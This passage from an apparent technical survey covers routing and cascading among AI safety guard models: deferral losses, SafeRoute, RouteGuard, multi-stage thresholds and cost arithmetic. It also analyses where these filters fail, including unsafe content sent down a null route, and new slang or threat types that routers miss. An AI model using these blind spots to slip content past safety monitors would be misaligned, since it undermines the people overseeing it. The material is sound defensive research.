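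All of these results also assume the same distribution for both losses. If new slang appears or the reviewers change, a model that minimised the surrogate on last year's posts is not guaranteed to perform well on this year's. This affects the model's deferral decisions as much as its predicted labels, because it learned where each expert was reliable from last year's posts too.

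## Routing among safety models that are already trained

A platform that wants a deferral rule usually already has its models. It may run a small guard model on every prompt and pay for access to a larger one. Joint training would mean retraining the classifier. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* that this could take weeks or months if the classifier is a large language model. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that retraining may also be impossible when the model isn't open.

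The two-stage setting first trains the classifier with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, then trains only the router while every other model stays frozen. The first stage may have happened years earlier and at another company. Errors about the experts can no longer affect the classifier's training, because the second stage doesn't change it. But the platform loses the main benefit of joint training, which is a classifier that focuses its capacity on the posts that the experts handle badly.

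Mao and colleagues describe two earlier methods, neither of which, in their view, covers a classifier that has already been through ordinary training. In 2021, Okati and colleagues alternated between training the classifier on cases where its loss was below the human's and fitting a rule that predicts which of the two has the lower loss. In 2022, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a post-hoc correction to the softmax and one-vs-all deferral losses for cases where those losses lead to underfitting, meaning that the classifier learns its own labels poorly.

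### A loss for the router alone

Their own 2023 loss gives the frozen classifier a single output, numbered 0, whose score is the classifier's highest label score. The router adds one trainable score for each of the J experts. Softmax turns these J + 1 scores into shares q₀ to q_J, and with cross-entropy the loss is

−[classifier is right] × log q₀ − Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y)) × log qⱼ

This is the joint surrogate with all the label outputs merged into one. The score of output 0 is fixed, but the router can reach any set of shares by adjusting its own scores, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. At the minimum, each share is proportional to its expected weight. On the plain-language post with a 20% chance of harm, a classifier that allows the post is right 80% of the time and the large model is right 89% of the time. Without fees, their shares are 0.47 and 0.53, so the router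 sends the post to the large model.

With cross-entropy in both stages, the bound on the excess deferral loss has two terms. The first is √2 times the square root of the classifier's excess training loss, which even a perfect router can't reduce. The second covers the router and, as printed, divides by the sum of the smallest weights the experts can have. This sum is zero if every expert can make an error with the maximum penalty of 1. The division isn't necessary for cross-entropy. Applying the classification bound separately at each input, where the weights add up to at most J + 1, limits the second term to √(2(J + 1)) times the square root of the router's excess surrogate loss.

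The cost cⱼ(x, y) can again combine error costs with a fee. Mao shows the fee's effect in an image experiment with jointly trained systems. When errors were the only cost, adding a medium-sized expert to a small and a large one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 78.7%. When each expert also had a base fee, higher for larger models, the same addition raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.4%.

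The 2023 loss has no such cost term for the classifier, so it gives the wrong weight to misses and wrongful blocks, just as the joint loss does.

### Giving the classifier its own cost

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) remove this restriction by treating the frozen classifier as one more expert. The deferral loss becomes the cost of whichever expert the router r picks:

Σⱼ cⱼ(x, y) × [r(x) = j]

For a small and a large guard model, let m be the router's score for the large one minus its score for the small one. The surrogate is

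c_small(x, y) × log(1 + exp(−m)) + c_large(x, y) × log(1 + exp(m))

Suppose that a post is harmful, the small guard allows it and the large guard blocks it. On the hypothetical platform, c_small is 10 and c_large is the fee of 0.05, so training raises m strongly. If the small guard is the only one to get the post right, c_small is 0 and c_large is 10.05, and training lowers m. At the minimum,

1 / (1 + exp(−m)) = expected c_small / (expected c_small + expected c_large)

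The router picks the large guard exactly when this fraction exceeds one half, which is when the large guard has the lower expected cost. For the plain 20% post, the expected costs are 2.00 for the small guard and 0.67 for the large one, so the fraction is 0.75 and the router defers. For the post in slang that the large guard doesn't recognize, the costs are 2.00 and 2.65, so the fraction is 0.43 and the router leaves the post with the small guard. The costs only have to be non-negative and bounded, so the platform can enter its own figures for misses, wrongful blocks and fees without rescaling them.

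This loss is also realizable H-consistent when the class of routers is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all of a router's scores by a constant gives another router in the class. Suppose some router in the class always picks a guard with zero cost. As its scores are scaled up, the surrogate loss falls towards zero, because the chosen guard contributes nothing and the logarithm attached to the other guard tends to zero. If the logarithms are to base 2, the surrogate is never smaller than the deferral loss, so driving the surrogate to zero also drives the deferral loss to zero.

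Mao and colleagues report that the 2023 loss has this property for constant costs but not for costs based on errors. The problem probably comes from inputs that both guards get right. On these inputs, the 2023 loss is −log q₀ − log q₁, which is lowest when both shares are one half, so training pulls the two scores together even though the choice makes no difference. If both guards are right on most traffic, this pull can shift the boundary on inputs where the choice does matter. Unless there is a fee, the 2025 loss assigns zero cost to both choices when both guards are right, so those inputs don't affect training.

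With more than two experts, the 2025 surrogate is

Σⱼ (Σ_{i≠j} cᵢ(x, y) − J + 2) × Ψ(qⱼ)

where J now counts the frozen classifier as well, and Ψ is a decreasing function such as −log. If only one of three guards is right and errors are the only cost, that guard has a weight of 1 and the other two have a weight of 0. If all three are right, however, every weight is −1, and with Ψ = −log the loss falls without limit as any share approaches zero.

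The theorems do not cover this case. Realizable consistency requires that at most one expert be right on any input, and the H-consistency bound requires nonnegative weights. Safety filtering routinely breaks the first condition because several models are often right on the same input. For example, any competent guard model recognises an ordinary recipe request as harmless.

A platform can satisfy the second condition by adding the same amount to every cost, which doesn't change which expert has the lowest cost. For three experts, adding 0.5 is enough. But then even a perfect router has a positive cost, so the realizable guarantee no longer applies. The platform can instead use Ψ(q) = 1 − q. The surrogate then equals the expected cost of picking expert j with probability qⱼ, Σⱼ cⱼ(x, y) × qⱼ, plus a term that the router can't influence. Inputs that every expert gets right cause no trouble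 with this choice, but the gradient nearly disappears when the router is confidently wrong, so training can stall.

Mao and colleagues designed their experiments to satisfy the strict condition. They simulated three experts, each correct only on its own separate share of the classes (30%, 30% and 40%), so exactly one expert was right about each image. Across four image datasets, the 2025 loss was 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the 2023 loss. They claim only that the new loss matches the old one on such data, and they leave experts with overlapping areas of expertise to future work.

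### SafeRoute

Two guard models that differ mainly in size give the same label to almost all inputs. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pairs Llama-Guard-3-1B, Meta's guard model with about one billion parameters, with the eight-billion-parameter version. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a chatbot how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the chatbot answers. The small guard labels the exchange harmful, while the large one correctly labels it safe.

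They first measured how much a perfect router could gain. Their oracle knows the true label and uses the large guard only where the small one is wrong and the large one is right. The measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are harmful with the share of harmful inputs flagged:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + wrongful blocks)

On the 1,689 test items of WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses, the small guard alone scored 0.670 and the large one 0.705. The oracle scored 0.810 while using the large guard's verdict on only 86 items (5.09%). It beat the large guard because it used the small guard's verdict wherever only the small guard was right. No platform could run this oracle, since it needs the true labels and both guards' verdicts, but its score shows how much the two models complement each other.

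To train a real router, Lee and colleagues ran both guards on the WildGuardMix training data. They labelled an example 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise. Because few examples were labelled 1, they had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example and labelled these by the same rule. They also balanced each training batch so that about half of its examples were labelled 1.

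The router is a small three-layer network. It takes the small guard's final-layer hidden state at the last token, from which that guard computes its verdict. The small guard runs on every input anyway, so obtaining this state adds almost no computation. If the router's score exceeds a threshold, the large guard classifies the input.

The router's performance depended on which features it used. When Lee and colleagues took them from ModernBERT, a separate text encoder, the router overfitted severely. Features from earlier layers of the small guard also worked less well than those from the last. Adding the large guard's representations improved accuracy, but computing them made the system slower than running the large guard on everything. The router therefore has to predict where the large guard will succeed using only the small guard's representations of the input.

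The comparison method was a confidence rule that defers whenever the entropy of the small guard's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits, which happens when the guard's estimated probability of harm is between about 11% and 89%. The table gives each method's routing F1 for two large guards. Routing F1 measures how well a method's deferrals match the 0/1 labels. Granite Guardian is a guard model from IBM.

| Test set | Entropy, Llama Guard 8B | SafeRoute, Llama Guard 8B | Entropy, Granite 8B | SafeRoute, Granite 8B |
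|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.311 | 0.505 | 0.406 | 0.613 |
| ToxicChat | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.489 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.417 | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.326 |
| WildGuardMix, with responses | 0.295 | 0.543 | 0.318 | 0.614 |
| XSTest | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.278 | 0.562 |
| HarmBench | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.435 | 0.559 |
| Average | 0.347 | 0.496 | 0.365 | 0.527 |

The learned router performed best on five of the six sets with either large guard. The exception both times was OpenAI Moderation, whose 1,680 prompts came from a different source than the training data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the router depends heavily on how well its training data represent the inputs it will receive. The entropy rule has no router to train, so it can't overfit in this way.

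Part of the average gap may come from the entropy threshold, which Lee and colleagues kept at 0.5 even after recalibrating the small guard's probabilities. All three recalibration methods lowered the average routing F1, one of them to 0.166. Better-calibrated probabilities should not make a confidence rule this much worse if the threshold is adjusted to match. A fairer test would have compared the methods at equal deferral rates.

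A routing F1 of 0.5 is also modest in absolute terms. For example, a router would score 0.5 if it found half of the useful deferrals and half of its deferrals were useful. The effect on the filter depends on safety F1 and latency, which Lee and colleagues measured on a single graphics processor. With Llama Guard 8B, the routed system clearly improved on the small guard and performed about as well as the large one, while adding less latency than any of the confidence rules. With Granite, it had a better trade-off between safety F1 and latency than those rules on four of the six sets. On the other two, OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, it was faster, but some confidence rules gained slightly more safety F1.

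Matching the large guard with less compute is useful, but it leaves most of the gap to the oracle open. On WildGuardMix, going from 0.670 to the large guard's 0.705 closes only a quarter of the gap to the oracle's 0.810.

### What the risk bound adds

Lee and colleagues prove a bound that compares their system with the oracle:

system's risk ≤ oracle's risk + M × √P(router's choice ≠ label)

Risk here is the expected cross-entropy of whichever guard decides, and M is the root mean square of the difference between the two guards' losses. The two systems differ only on inputs where the router's choice differs from the label, and the gap on those inputs is the difference between the guards' losses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore bounds the difference in risk by M times the square root of the probability that the router's choice differs from the label.

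The bound tightens slowly as the router improves because of the square root. On WildGuardMix, a router that never defers disagrees with the label on 5.09% of the items, so its bound is the oracle's risk plus 0.226 × M. If a trained router with an F1 of 0.543 makes equally many errors in each direction, it disagrees on about 4.6% of the items, and its bound is only slightly lower, at the oracle's risk plus 0.216 × M.

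### The missing half of the label

The label is the same for three different outcomes. The table shows what the hypothetical platform saves in each case by using the large guard, at a fee of 0.05, instead of relying on the small one.

| Which guard is right | Saving on a harmful post | Saving on a harmless post | SafeRoute label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large one | 9.95 | 3.95 | 1 |
| Only the small one | −10.05 | −4.05 | 0 |
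| Both | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

When both guards are right or both are wrong, deferring wastes only the fee. When only the small guard is right, deferring turns a correct decision into an error. Ignoring fees and counting all errors equally, the gain in accuracy from deferring an input is

P(small wrong, large right) − P(small right, large wrong)

A router trained on SafeRoute's label estimates only the probability that deferral corrects an error, and ignores the probability that it introduces one. Suppose these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.20 for one kind of prompt, and 0.10 and 0 for another. On average, deferring 100 prompts of the first kind corrects 15 errors and introduces 20, while deferring 100 of the second kind corrects 10 and introduces none. The right policy is to defer only the second kind, but no threshold produces it because the router gives the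 first kind the higher score. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 defers only the first kind, where deferral adds errors overall. A lower threshold defers both kinds, and a higher one defers neither.

The flaw would disappear if the router could predict the label perfectly, since the two outcomes can't both happen on the same input. It matters whenever the router's predictions are uncertain, and routing F1 scores around 0.5 suggest that they often are. A threshold of 0.5 would also be safe if the probabilities were accurate, because when the first is above 0.5, the second must be below it. But training on balanced batches inflates the router's scores, so the threshold no longer guarantees this. If 5.09% of the original examples have the label 1, a score of 0.5 after balanced training corresponds to a true probability of only about 5%.

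The published scores allow an estimate of how common the neglected outcome is. The WildGuardMix test set has 282 harmful and 1,407 harmless items, and the large guard corrects 86 of the small guard's errors. Combined with the three F1 scores, these counts imply that the large guard gets wrong between about 38 and 103 items that the small guard gets right. The second probability is therefore of the same order as the first. Errors that deferral introduces lower the safety F1 that Lee and colleagues measured, but the training label and the routing F1 based on it do not account for them.

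Another difficulty is that a label recording only which model was right doesn't show how serious each error is. Suppose that on 100 posts of some kind, the large guard corrects eight wrongful blocks but introduces four misses. Deferring to it reduces the number of errors by four. But if the penalty is 4 for each wrongful block and 10 for each miss, deferring removes 32 in penalties and adds 40, so the total penalty rises by 8.

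The two-expert loss from 2025 handles both problems with data that Lee and colleagues already had, since they ran both guards on every training example. Subtracting the smaller cost from both costs leaves the best choice unchanged. Each example's label is then the guard with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs. Without fees, examples on which the guards agree have no weight. For the prompts above, the loss is lowest when the router outputs 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43, for the first kind and 1 for the second. With a threshold of one half, the router keeps the first kind and defers the second.

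### RouteGuard

Models of different sizes tend to share the same strengths, so there may be more to gain from models trained for different threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single guard model has to compress conflicting standards into one set of parameters. For example, an AI agent that deletes emails without permission breaks the rules for agents, but the text of its actions may contain nothing a content filter would flag.

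GuardZoo is a benchmark built from nine existing datasets. It contains 32,460 conversations, about half of them unsafe, and sorts violations into 15 categories. More than a third of the unsafe conversations belong to several categories. Three commercial language models labelled every conversation, and human annotators settled the 12,327 cases in which the models disagreed. All three models agreed on the other 62% of the labels, so errors that they share could remain.

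RouteGuard has five experts, each a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The experts cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. Each one learns to list the violations in its own domain and to answer "none" otherwise, even if the conversation is unsafe for a different reason. The router is another guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters, which lists the domains that need checking. For benign inputs it outputs an empty set, called the null route, and no expert runs. The final verdict is the union of the violations the selected experts list. If they all answer "none", the conversation passes as safe.

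This router is trained to predict the domains in which a violation exists, whether or not the expert for each domain would recognise it. If the cybersecurity expert consistently misses some type of attack, the router still sends those attacks to that expert. A deferral loss would instead train the router on the experts' results.

The experts are better than a general model of the same size in most domains. The table gives the average F1 over each domain's categories.

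| Model | Agent | Cyber | Social | Non-violent | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised expert, 0.6B | 94.4 | 83.7 | 70.7 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| General guard, 0.6B | 80.6 | 80.6 | 68.9 | 82.6 | 73.1 |
| General guard, 8B | 83.1 | 81.4 | 74.2 | 82.8 | 78.3 |

Agent safety benefited most, with the small expert beating even the 8B general model by 11 points. The larger general model did better than the small expert on social risks and non-violent misconduct.

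The system as a whole was only slightly better at deciding whether a conversation is safe. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned single guard models on the same data and tested everything on held-out conversations from seven of the nine sources. The category score in the table pools the individual category decisions on unsafe conversations.

| System | Safe/unsafe accuracy | F1 for unsafe | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
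| Qwen3Guard-8B without fine-tuning | 76.1% | 80.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, fine-tuned | 89.2% | 91.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 89.0% | 91.3 | 71.8 |
| RouteGuard-0.6B | 86.3% | 88.7 | 70.6 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 89.2% | 91.5 | 71.9 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 91.5 | 72.2 |

RouteGuard-8B was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than a single fine-tuned 8B model, a difference of about ten conversations in a test set of roughly 5,160. RouteGuard-0.6B was less accurate than the single fine-tuned 0.6B model, which reached 87.4%. Fine-tuning alone had raised the 8B model's accuracy by almost 13 points, so the training data mattered far more than the routing. Mo and colleagues call the category gains "modest but consistent" and say the system's main advantage is in naming the type of violation.

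The design also doesn't save compute compared with a single guard the same size as the router. RouteGuard-8B runs an 8B router on every conversation and then up to five experts, so it uses about as much compute as one 8B guard on benign traffic and more on all other traffic.

The results were more favourable on the two sources that Mo and colleagues kept out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. RouteGuard-8B was 87.1% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the best fine-tuned single model there, Llama Guard 3 8B. Its category F1 was 53.0, against 46.4. But the F1 for unsafe conversations was almost the same, at 66.3 and 66.1, and both scores were far below the 90 or more that the systems reached on the sources used in training.

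Accuracy and F1, combined with the total of 6,663 conversations in the two sources, imply that RouteGuard-8B caught about 850 unsafe conversations and Llama Guard about 990. RouteGuard therefore missed about 140 more unsafe conversations but wrongly blocked about 300 fewer safe ones. At the hypothetical platform's prices, the extra misses would cost about 1,400 and the avoided blocks would save about 1,200, so RouteGuard would be more expensive to use despite its higher accuracy and slightly higher F1.

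Mo and colleagues also tested routing based on the experts' performance. They trained five general experts that differed only in their random seeds, and labelled each training input with the group of experts whose combined answer best matched the correct one. With a 0.6B router, choosing two of these experts worked slightly better than RouteGuard on average across categories. A 4B router improved RouteGuard but barely helped the general experts. This fits the earlier formula for the gain from deferring, since nearly identical experts rarely disagree and even an excellent router can gain little by choosing among them.

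### When no expert looks

RouteGuard's union rule lets any selected expert flag a conversation, but the null route comes first and can overrule all of them in advance. If the router sends a fraction n of unsafe conversations down the null route, and the selected experts overlook a fraction e of the rest, the system misses

n + (1 − n) × e

If the router fails to send 5% of unsafe conversations to an expert, and the experts miss 5% of those they see, the system misses 9.75% of unsafe conversations. Even perfect experts would leave the 5% they never saw. The router can allow a conversation alone, but blocking one requires both the router and an expert to flag it. Sending a harmless conversation to an expert is therefore an easier error to correct, because the expert can still answer "none", and only the computation is wasted.

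A platform that considers misses worse than wrongful blocks should therefore use the null route sparingly. On the hypothetical platform, allowing a plain-language post without consulting the large model made sense only if the post's chance of being harmful was below about 5%. A router that outputs the most probable set of domains can choose the null route at a much higher risk. If it assigns 40% to the empty set, 30% to the agent domain and 30% to the cybersecurity domain, it outputs the empty set even though those probabilities imply a 60% chance that the conversation is unsafe. The platform would need to read the probability of the empty set and accept the null route only when that probability is very high.

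Accuracy depends on the router. Simpler methods that used the same kind of domain experts and also had a null route scored between 71.3% and 80.1% on familiar sources, while RouteGuard's larger versions reached 89.2%. The lowest score came from a router that copies the domains of the most similar training examples. The published scores don't separate unsafe conversations that a router sent down the null route from those that an expert examined and judged safe.

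To add a new threat domain, RouteGuard's developers train one new expert, leave the old ones frozen and update the router. Mo and colleagues simulated this by introducing the five domains one after another. Single guard models fine-tuned on each domain in turn got worse at naming violations, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance. However, its router had access at each step to a sample of 20% of the data from all domains, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on such a sample. Until the router has learned the new domain, it may classify the new threat as benign and send it down the null route, so the new expert never receives it. A platform can find such failures only by checking a sample of the conversations that took the null route.

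## Cascades that decide after each model has run

RouteGuard's router chooses the experts before any of them has examined the conversation. In a cascade, the decision to involve a reviewer can depend on the large model's verdict.

The two designs are the same with only a classifier and one expert, if the router uses the classifier's score. They differ once there is a third decision-maker. On the hypothetical platform, the large model outputs "harmless" three times out of four for the plain post with a 20% chance of harm. In those cases, the cascade's fee is 0.05, without the reviewer's additional 0.50.

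But each stage a post passes through adds a fee. If a share u of the posts that reach the large model go on to a reviewer, the average fee is 0.05 + 0.50 × u, compared with 0.50 for sending them all straight to the reviewer. The cascade is cheaper only if the large model settles more than 10% of them. Delays also add up. A few seconds for the large model matter little before a review that takes minutes, but may be too long for a chatbot that has to answer at once.

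Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that a cascade is worthwhile only when a model's output gives a much better estimate of answer quality than the input alone does. Otherwise, the system should route each input directly to one model.

### Two thresholds and the band between them

Let p be the probability of harm given everything the cascade has computed so far, and V the expected cost of passing the post on, including all later errors and fees. Allowing the post has an expected cost of 10 × p and blocking it 4 × (1 − p). Choosing the cheapest of the three options gives the rule

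allow if p < V/10

block if p > 1 − V/4

pass the post on otherwise

*Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) derives this rule for cascades of any length. It gives every error a penalty of 1, so the band runs from V to 1 − V, symmetric around one half. Unequal penalties shift the band. If V is above 2.86, there is no band, because 2.86 is the highest expected penalty for a post when the classifier makes the better of its two choices. This happens with slang that neither expert understands. At the chance of harm where the classifier is least sure, about 29%, the expected penalty for using the large model would be 2.91.

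V itself usually depends on p. If the large model has the last word, V is 0.45 + 1.1 × p for plain-language posts, and solving for the two points where passing on stops being cheapest gives

lower threshold = (4 × (1 − specificity) + fee) / (10 × sensitivity + 4 × (1 − specificity))

upper threshold = (4 × specificity − fee) / (4 × specificity + 10 × (1 − sensitivity))

With the large model's sensitivity of 0.85, specificity of 0.90 and fee of 0.05, the thresholds are 5.1% and 69.6%. For a reviewer who receives posts directly from the classifier, the thresholds are 7.2% and 76.7%. In either case, a higher fee would raise the lower threshold and reduce the upper one.

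*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) applies a rule of this form to requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the hidden states Gemini has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. A language model classifies only the prompts whose probe score falls between the two thresholds.

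They began with a simpler band that extends equally far on either side of the probe's decision threshold, which they call suboptimal. How much worse it does than the best band depends on the next stage. On a log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), the best band for the large model above extends 2.0 below the classifier's decision threshold and 1.7 above it, so a symmetric band would do nearly as well. If the large model instead had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.70, the best band would extend 1.1 below and 3.8 above. Such a model would seldom miss harm but often block harmless posts, so it would be most useful for checking posts that already look harmful.

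Some filters have only the lower threshold, so the first stage can clear a post or pass it on but can't block it. Trapeznikov and colleagues describe the detection cascades used in computer vision as working this way. Only the last stage can declare a positive, and each earlier stage can raise many false alarms but must miss almost no positives. The design suits problems with few positives, since few inputs would reach an upper threshold.

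Deferring the clearest cases can still increase the expected loss. Blocking a post with a 99% chance of harm has an expected loss of 0.04. Passing it to the large model and accepting that model's answer raises this to 1.54, because the model misses 15% of harmful posts. If a later stage also takes the classifier's score into account, the expected loss falls to little more than the large model's fee. A platform may accept that fee to keep its weakest model from removing posts alone.

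### Working backwards from the reviewer

In a three-stage cascade, the value of passing a post to the large model depends on what the cascade will do with the model's answer, so the calculation starts at the last stage. Trapeznikov and colleagues prove that each stage can be optimised alone once V, which they call the cost-to-go, accounts for the best decisions at all later stages.

The reviewer comes last, so the thresholds of 7.2% and 76.7% apply to whatever probability the cascade holds after the large model has run. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "harmful" changes p to

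0.85 × p / (0.85 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p))

and a verdict of "harmless" changes it to

0.15 × p / (0.15 × p + 0.90 × (1 − p))

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the large model's, both among harmful posts and among harmless ones. If the two tend to err on the same posts, the review is worth less and V rises.

The cost-to-go at the first stage is the large model's fee plus the average cost of the best next step after each verdict. For p between about 1% and 28%, the best plan is to accept a "harmless" verdict and have a reviewer check a "harmful" one. Accepting "harmless" adds 1.5 × p in misses, and the reviews add 0.07 + 0.78 × p in errors and fees. Including the large model's fee, V is 0.12 + 2.28 × p. Setting this equal to 10 × p gives a lower threshold of 1.6%. The same calculation at the other end gives an upper threshold of 93.6%.

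| Chance of harm after the classifier | First step | If the large model answers "harmless" | If it answers "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | Allow | | |
| 1.6% to 28% | Ask the large model | Allow | Ask the reviewer |
| 28% to 32% | Ask the large model | Allow | Block |
| 32% to 93.6% | Ask the large model | Ask the reviewer | Block |
| Above 93.6% | Block | | |

When the classifier's probability is between 28% and 32%, either verdict from the large model moves the probability far enough that a review isn't worth its fee. Outside that range, the reviewer sees a post only when the large model's verdict differs from the decision the classifier would have made on its own.

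Putting a reviewer behind the large model lowers the first threshold from 5.1% to 1.6%. For a post with a 3% chance of harm, the expected loss is 0.30 if the platform allows it and 0.48 if the large model makes the final decision, mostly because of wrongful blocks. If a reviewer checks the large model's "harmful" verdicts, the expected loss falls to 0.19. A platform that tunes each stage against the next one alone would never pass this post on. Jitkrittum and colleagues suggest a simple method for longer cascades, in which each stage's rule predicts whether to defer to the following model. If the rule compares only those two models, it also ignores the benefit of later stages.

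These probabilities are seldom known in practice, so Trapeznikov and colleagues train the rule directly. They represent the band with two ordinary classifiers, one biased towards "harmful" and the other towards "harmless". The stage decides when the two agree and otherwise passes the case on. For each training example, the cost-to-go is the total of the errors and fees it would incur at the later stages as they currently stand. Training starts with a cascade that passes every case to the last stage, then improves one stage at a time, from last to first and back again, until the stages stop changing.

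This procedure converges to a local minimum, which may not be the best cascade. For two stages, the paper's bound on generalisation error contains a term that shrinks only as more training examples reach the second stage. A first stage that classifies nearly every example itself therefore leaves little data for training the second.

Their motivating example is explosives screening with an infrared imager or metal detector, then a slower body scanner, then human inspection. Each stage takes a new measurement. In moderation, the large model usually reads the same text as the classifier, so their errors are more likely to overlap.

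### When the first model's score is enough

The thresholds above suit plain-language posts, but coded posts need a different pair. A cascade that decides from the first model's score alone has to use the same pair for both.

For two models and equal error costs, Jitkrittum and colleagues state that a confidence threshold achieves the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate exactly when two rankings of the inputs match. One ranks inputs by the first model's probability of being right, and the other by that probability minus the second model's. The rankings match if the second model is equally likely to be right on every input, but they can also match when its accuracy varies. For example, if the first model is right on 60%, 70% and 90% of three kinds of post, and the second on 85%, 90% and 95%, deferring gains 25, 20 and 5 percentage points, so the posts the first model is least certain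 about still gain most. If the second model were right on only 60% of the first kind, deferring those posts would gain nothing, yet a confidence threshold would defer them first.

Dekoninck and colleagues find that, for cascades of any length, a fixed threshold at each stage matches their cascading strategy only under similar restrictions. Fees and the estimated quality of the models still to run must be the same for every input, and a sequence of models must be no better than its last member.

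Unequal error costs complicate the choice of threshold. On the platform, a plain post with a 5.1% chance of harm and one with a 69.6% chance both sit at the edge of the large model's band, but the classifier's expected losses on them are 0.51 and 1.22. No single threshold on expected loss puts both posts at the edge, but two separate thresholds on p, the chance of harm, can.

Besides specialists and noisy labels, Jitkrittum and colleagues identify a third case in which confidence fails, when the data change after training. They trained a small and a large image classifier on data in which some classes had 500 examples and others 50, then tested both on equal numbers from each class. The large model did better on the rare classes, but the small model's confidence poorly predicted where the large model would do better. New types of abuse could cause the same problem in a filter, since they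 are rare in last year's training data.

Their remedy is a small network that reads the first model's output probabilities and predicts

[second model is right] − [first model is right]

The target is +1 when deferral corrects an error, −1 when it introduces one and 0 otherwise, so it includes the harmful deferrals that SafeRoute's label leaves out. When the training loss is squared error, the best prediction is the second model's chance of being right minus the first's. The optimal rule compares this difference with the fee. For a safety filter, the target would be the cost of the first model's decision minus the cost-to-go.

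In the specialist test, the second model was trained on every dog image in a large collection but only a small fraction of the other images. Learned rules worked better than confidence in this test, especially when the system could defer only a few images. They also worked better with randomised labels and after the change in class frequencies. When the second model was trained on all the images, confidence was highly competitive with the learned rules.

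A learned rule can't improve on confidence when nothing in its input predicts where the second model errs. It may also add little when the second model's probabilities are perfectly accurate, because the first model is already estimating the same quantities. A learned rule can also overfit. When the second model was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage was harder to predict, and a network with only 64 and 16 units in its hidden layers fitted its training data far better than new images. All of these tests used images, so they don't directly measure how often a text filter needs a learned rule.

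### Combining a router with a cascade

Dekoninck and colleagues propose *cascade routing*, which can skip stages and so avoid the large model's fee on coded posts. At each step, the system considers every set of models that includes those already run. It values each set at its estimated quality minus λ times its total cost. It then runs the cheapest new model in the best set, updates its estimates and repeats until the best set contains no new models. With k models there can be 2ᵏ sets, but if adding a model to a set lowers its value, the system can discard every larger set that contains both that set and the added model.

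On the 1,000 posts from the earlier example, the combined rule allows the 900 low-risk posts, sends the 20 coded posts straight to the reviewer, and sends the 80 plain uncertain posts to the large model first. The expected cost is about 151, compared with 152 for the pure cascade and 159 for the best router. But about 20 of the 80 plain posts go on to a reviewer, so the combined rule needs about 40 reviews, while the router needs 20. A platform with no spare reviewers might prefer the router.

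The optimality theorem for cascade routing takes the current estimates as fixed and doesn't model how later outputs will change them, so a set that includes the reviewer is charged the reviewer's full fee. For the post with a 3% chance of harm, the two fees come to 0.55. Even an error-free reviewer would then look worse than allowing the post at 0.30, although the best cascade would call the reviewer for only 12% of such posts. The method can also make a set look better than it is, because it credits the set with the quality of its best answer. When two models disagree, the system may not know which one is right.

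Dekoninck and colleagues compared the strategies by the area under a curve of answer quality against cost. In the table, the baseline mixes models in fixed proportions regardless of the query. The first two rows use quality estimates simulated by adding noise to the true values. The last two use real estimates based on the models' output probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Baseline | Routing | Threshold cascade | Cascade routing |
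|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models, low noise | 70.5 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Eleven models, high noise | 70.5 | 72.7 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| Llama models, multiple choice | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| Gemma models, multiple choice | 61.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 64.8 |

Multiple choice is the closest of these tasks to a guard model's verdict, since the answer is a single label with no reasoning to inspect. On multiple-choice questions, cascade routing was less than one point better than routing, and the threshold cascade with Gemma models did worse than ignoring the query. More accurate estimates would have improved results much more than the better theory did.

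### What stage one clears, nobody else sees

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 are harmful. Stage one clears 975,000 and sends the other 25,000, including 4,500 harmful ones, to stage two. Stage two settles 20,000 of these and sends the remaining 5,000 to human reviewers.

| Stage | Posts | Price per post | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,000,000 | $0.0001 | $100 |
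| Large model | 25,000 | $0.01 | $250 |
| Human reviewers | 5,000 | $0.50 | $2,500 |

The cascade costs $2,850 in total, while running the large model on every post would cost $10,000 and having humans review every post would cost $500,000. Coverage is 97.5% at stage one and 99.5% before human review.

Stage one passes on 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful posts, so its recall is 90%. As with RouteGuard's null route, later stages can't catch the other 500, however accurate they are. If the large model wrongly clears 225 of the 4,500 and reviewers wrongly clear another 100, the cascade misses 825 posts and its recall falls to 83.5%. Better reviewers could prevent at most 100 of those misses, although reviewers account for 88% of the cost.

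Accuracy barely reflects these problems. With perfect later stages, the cascade classifies 99.95% of posts correctly but misses one in ten harmful posts. Because only 0.5% of posts are harmful, even a filter that allows everything is 99.5% accurate.

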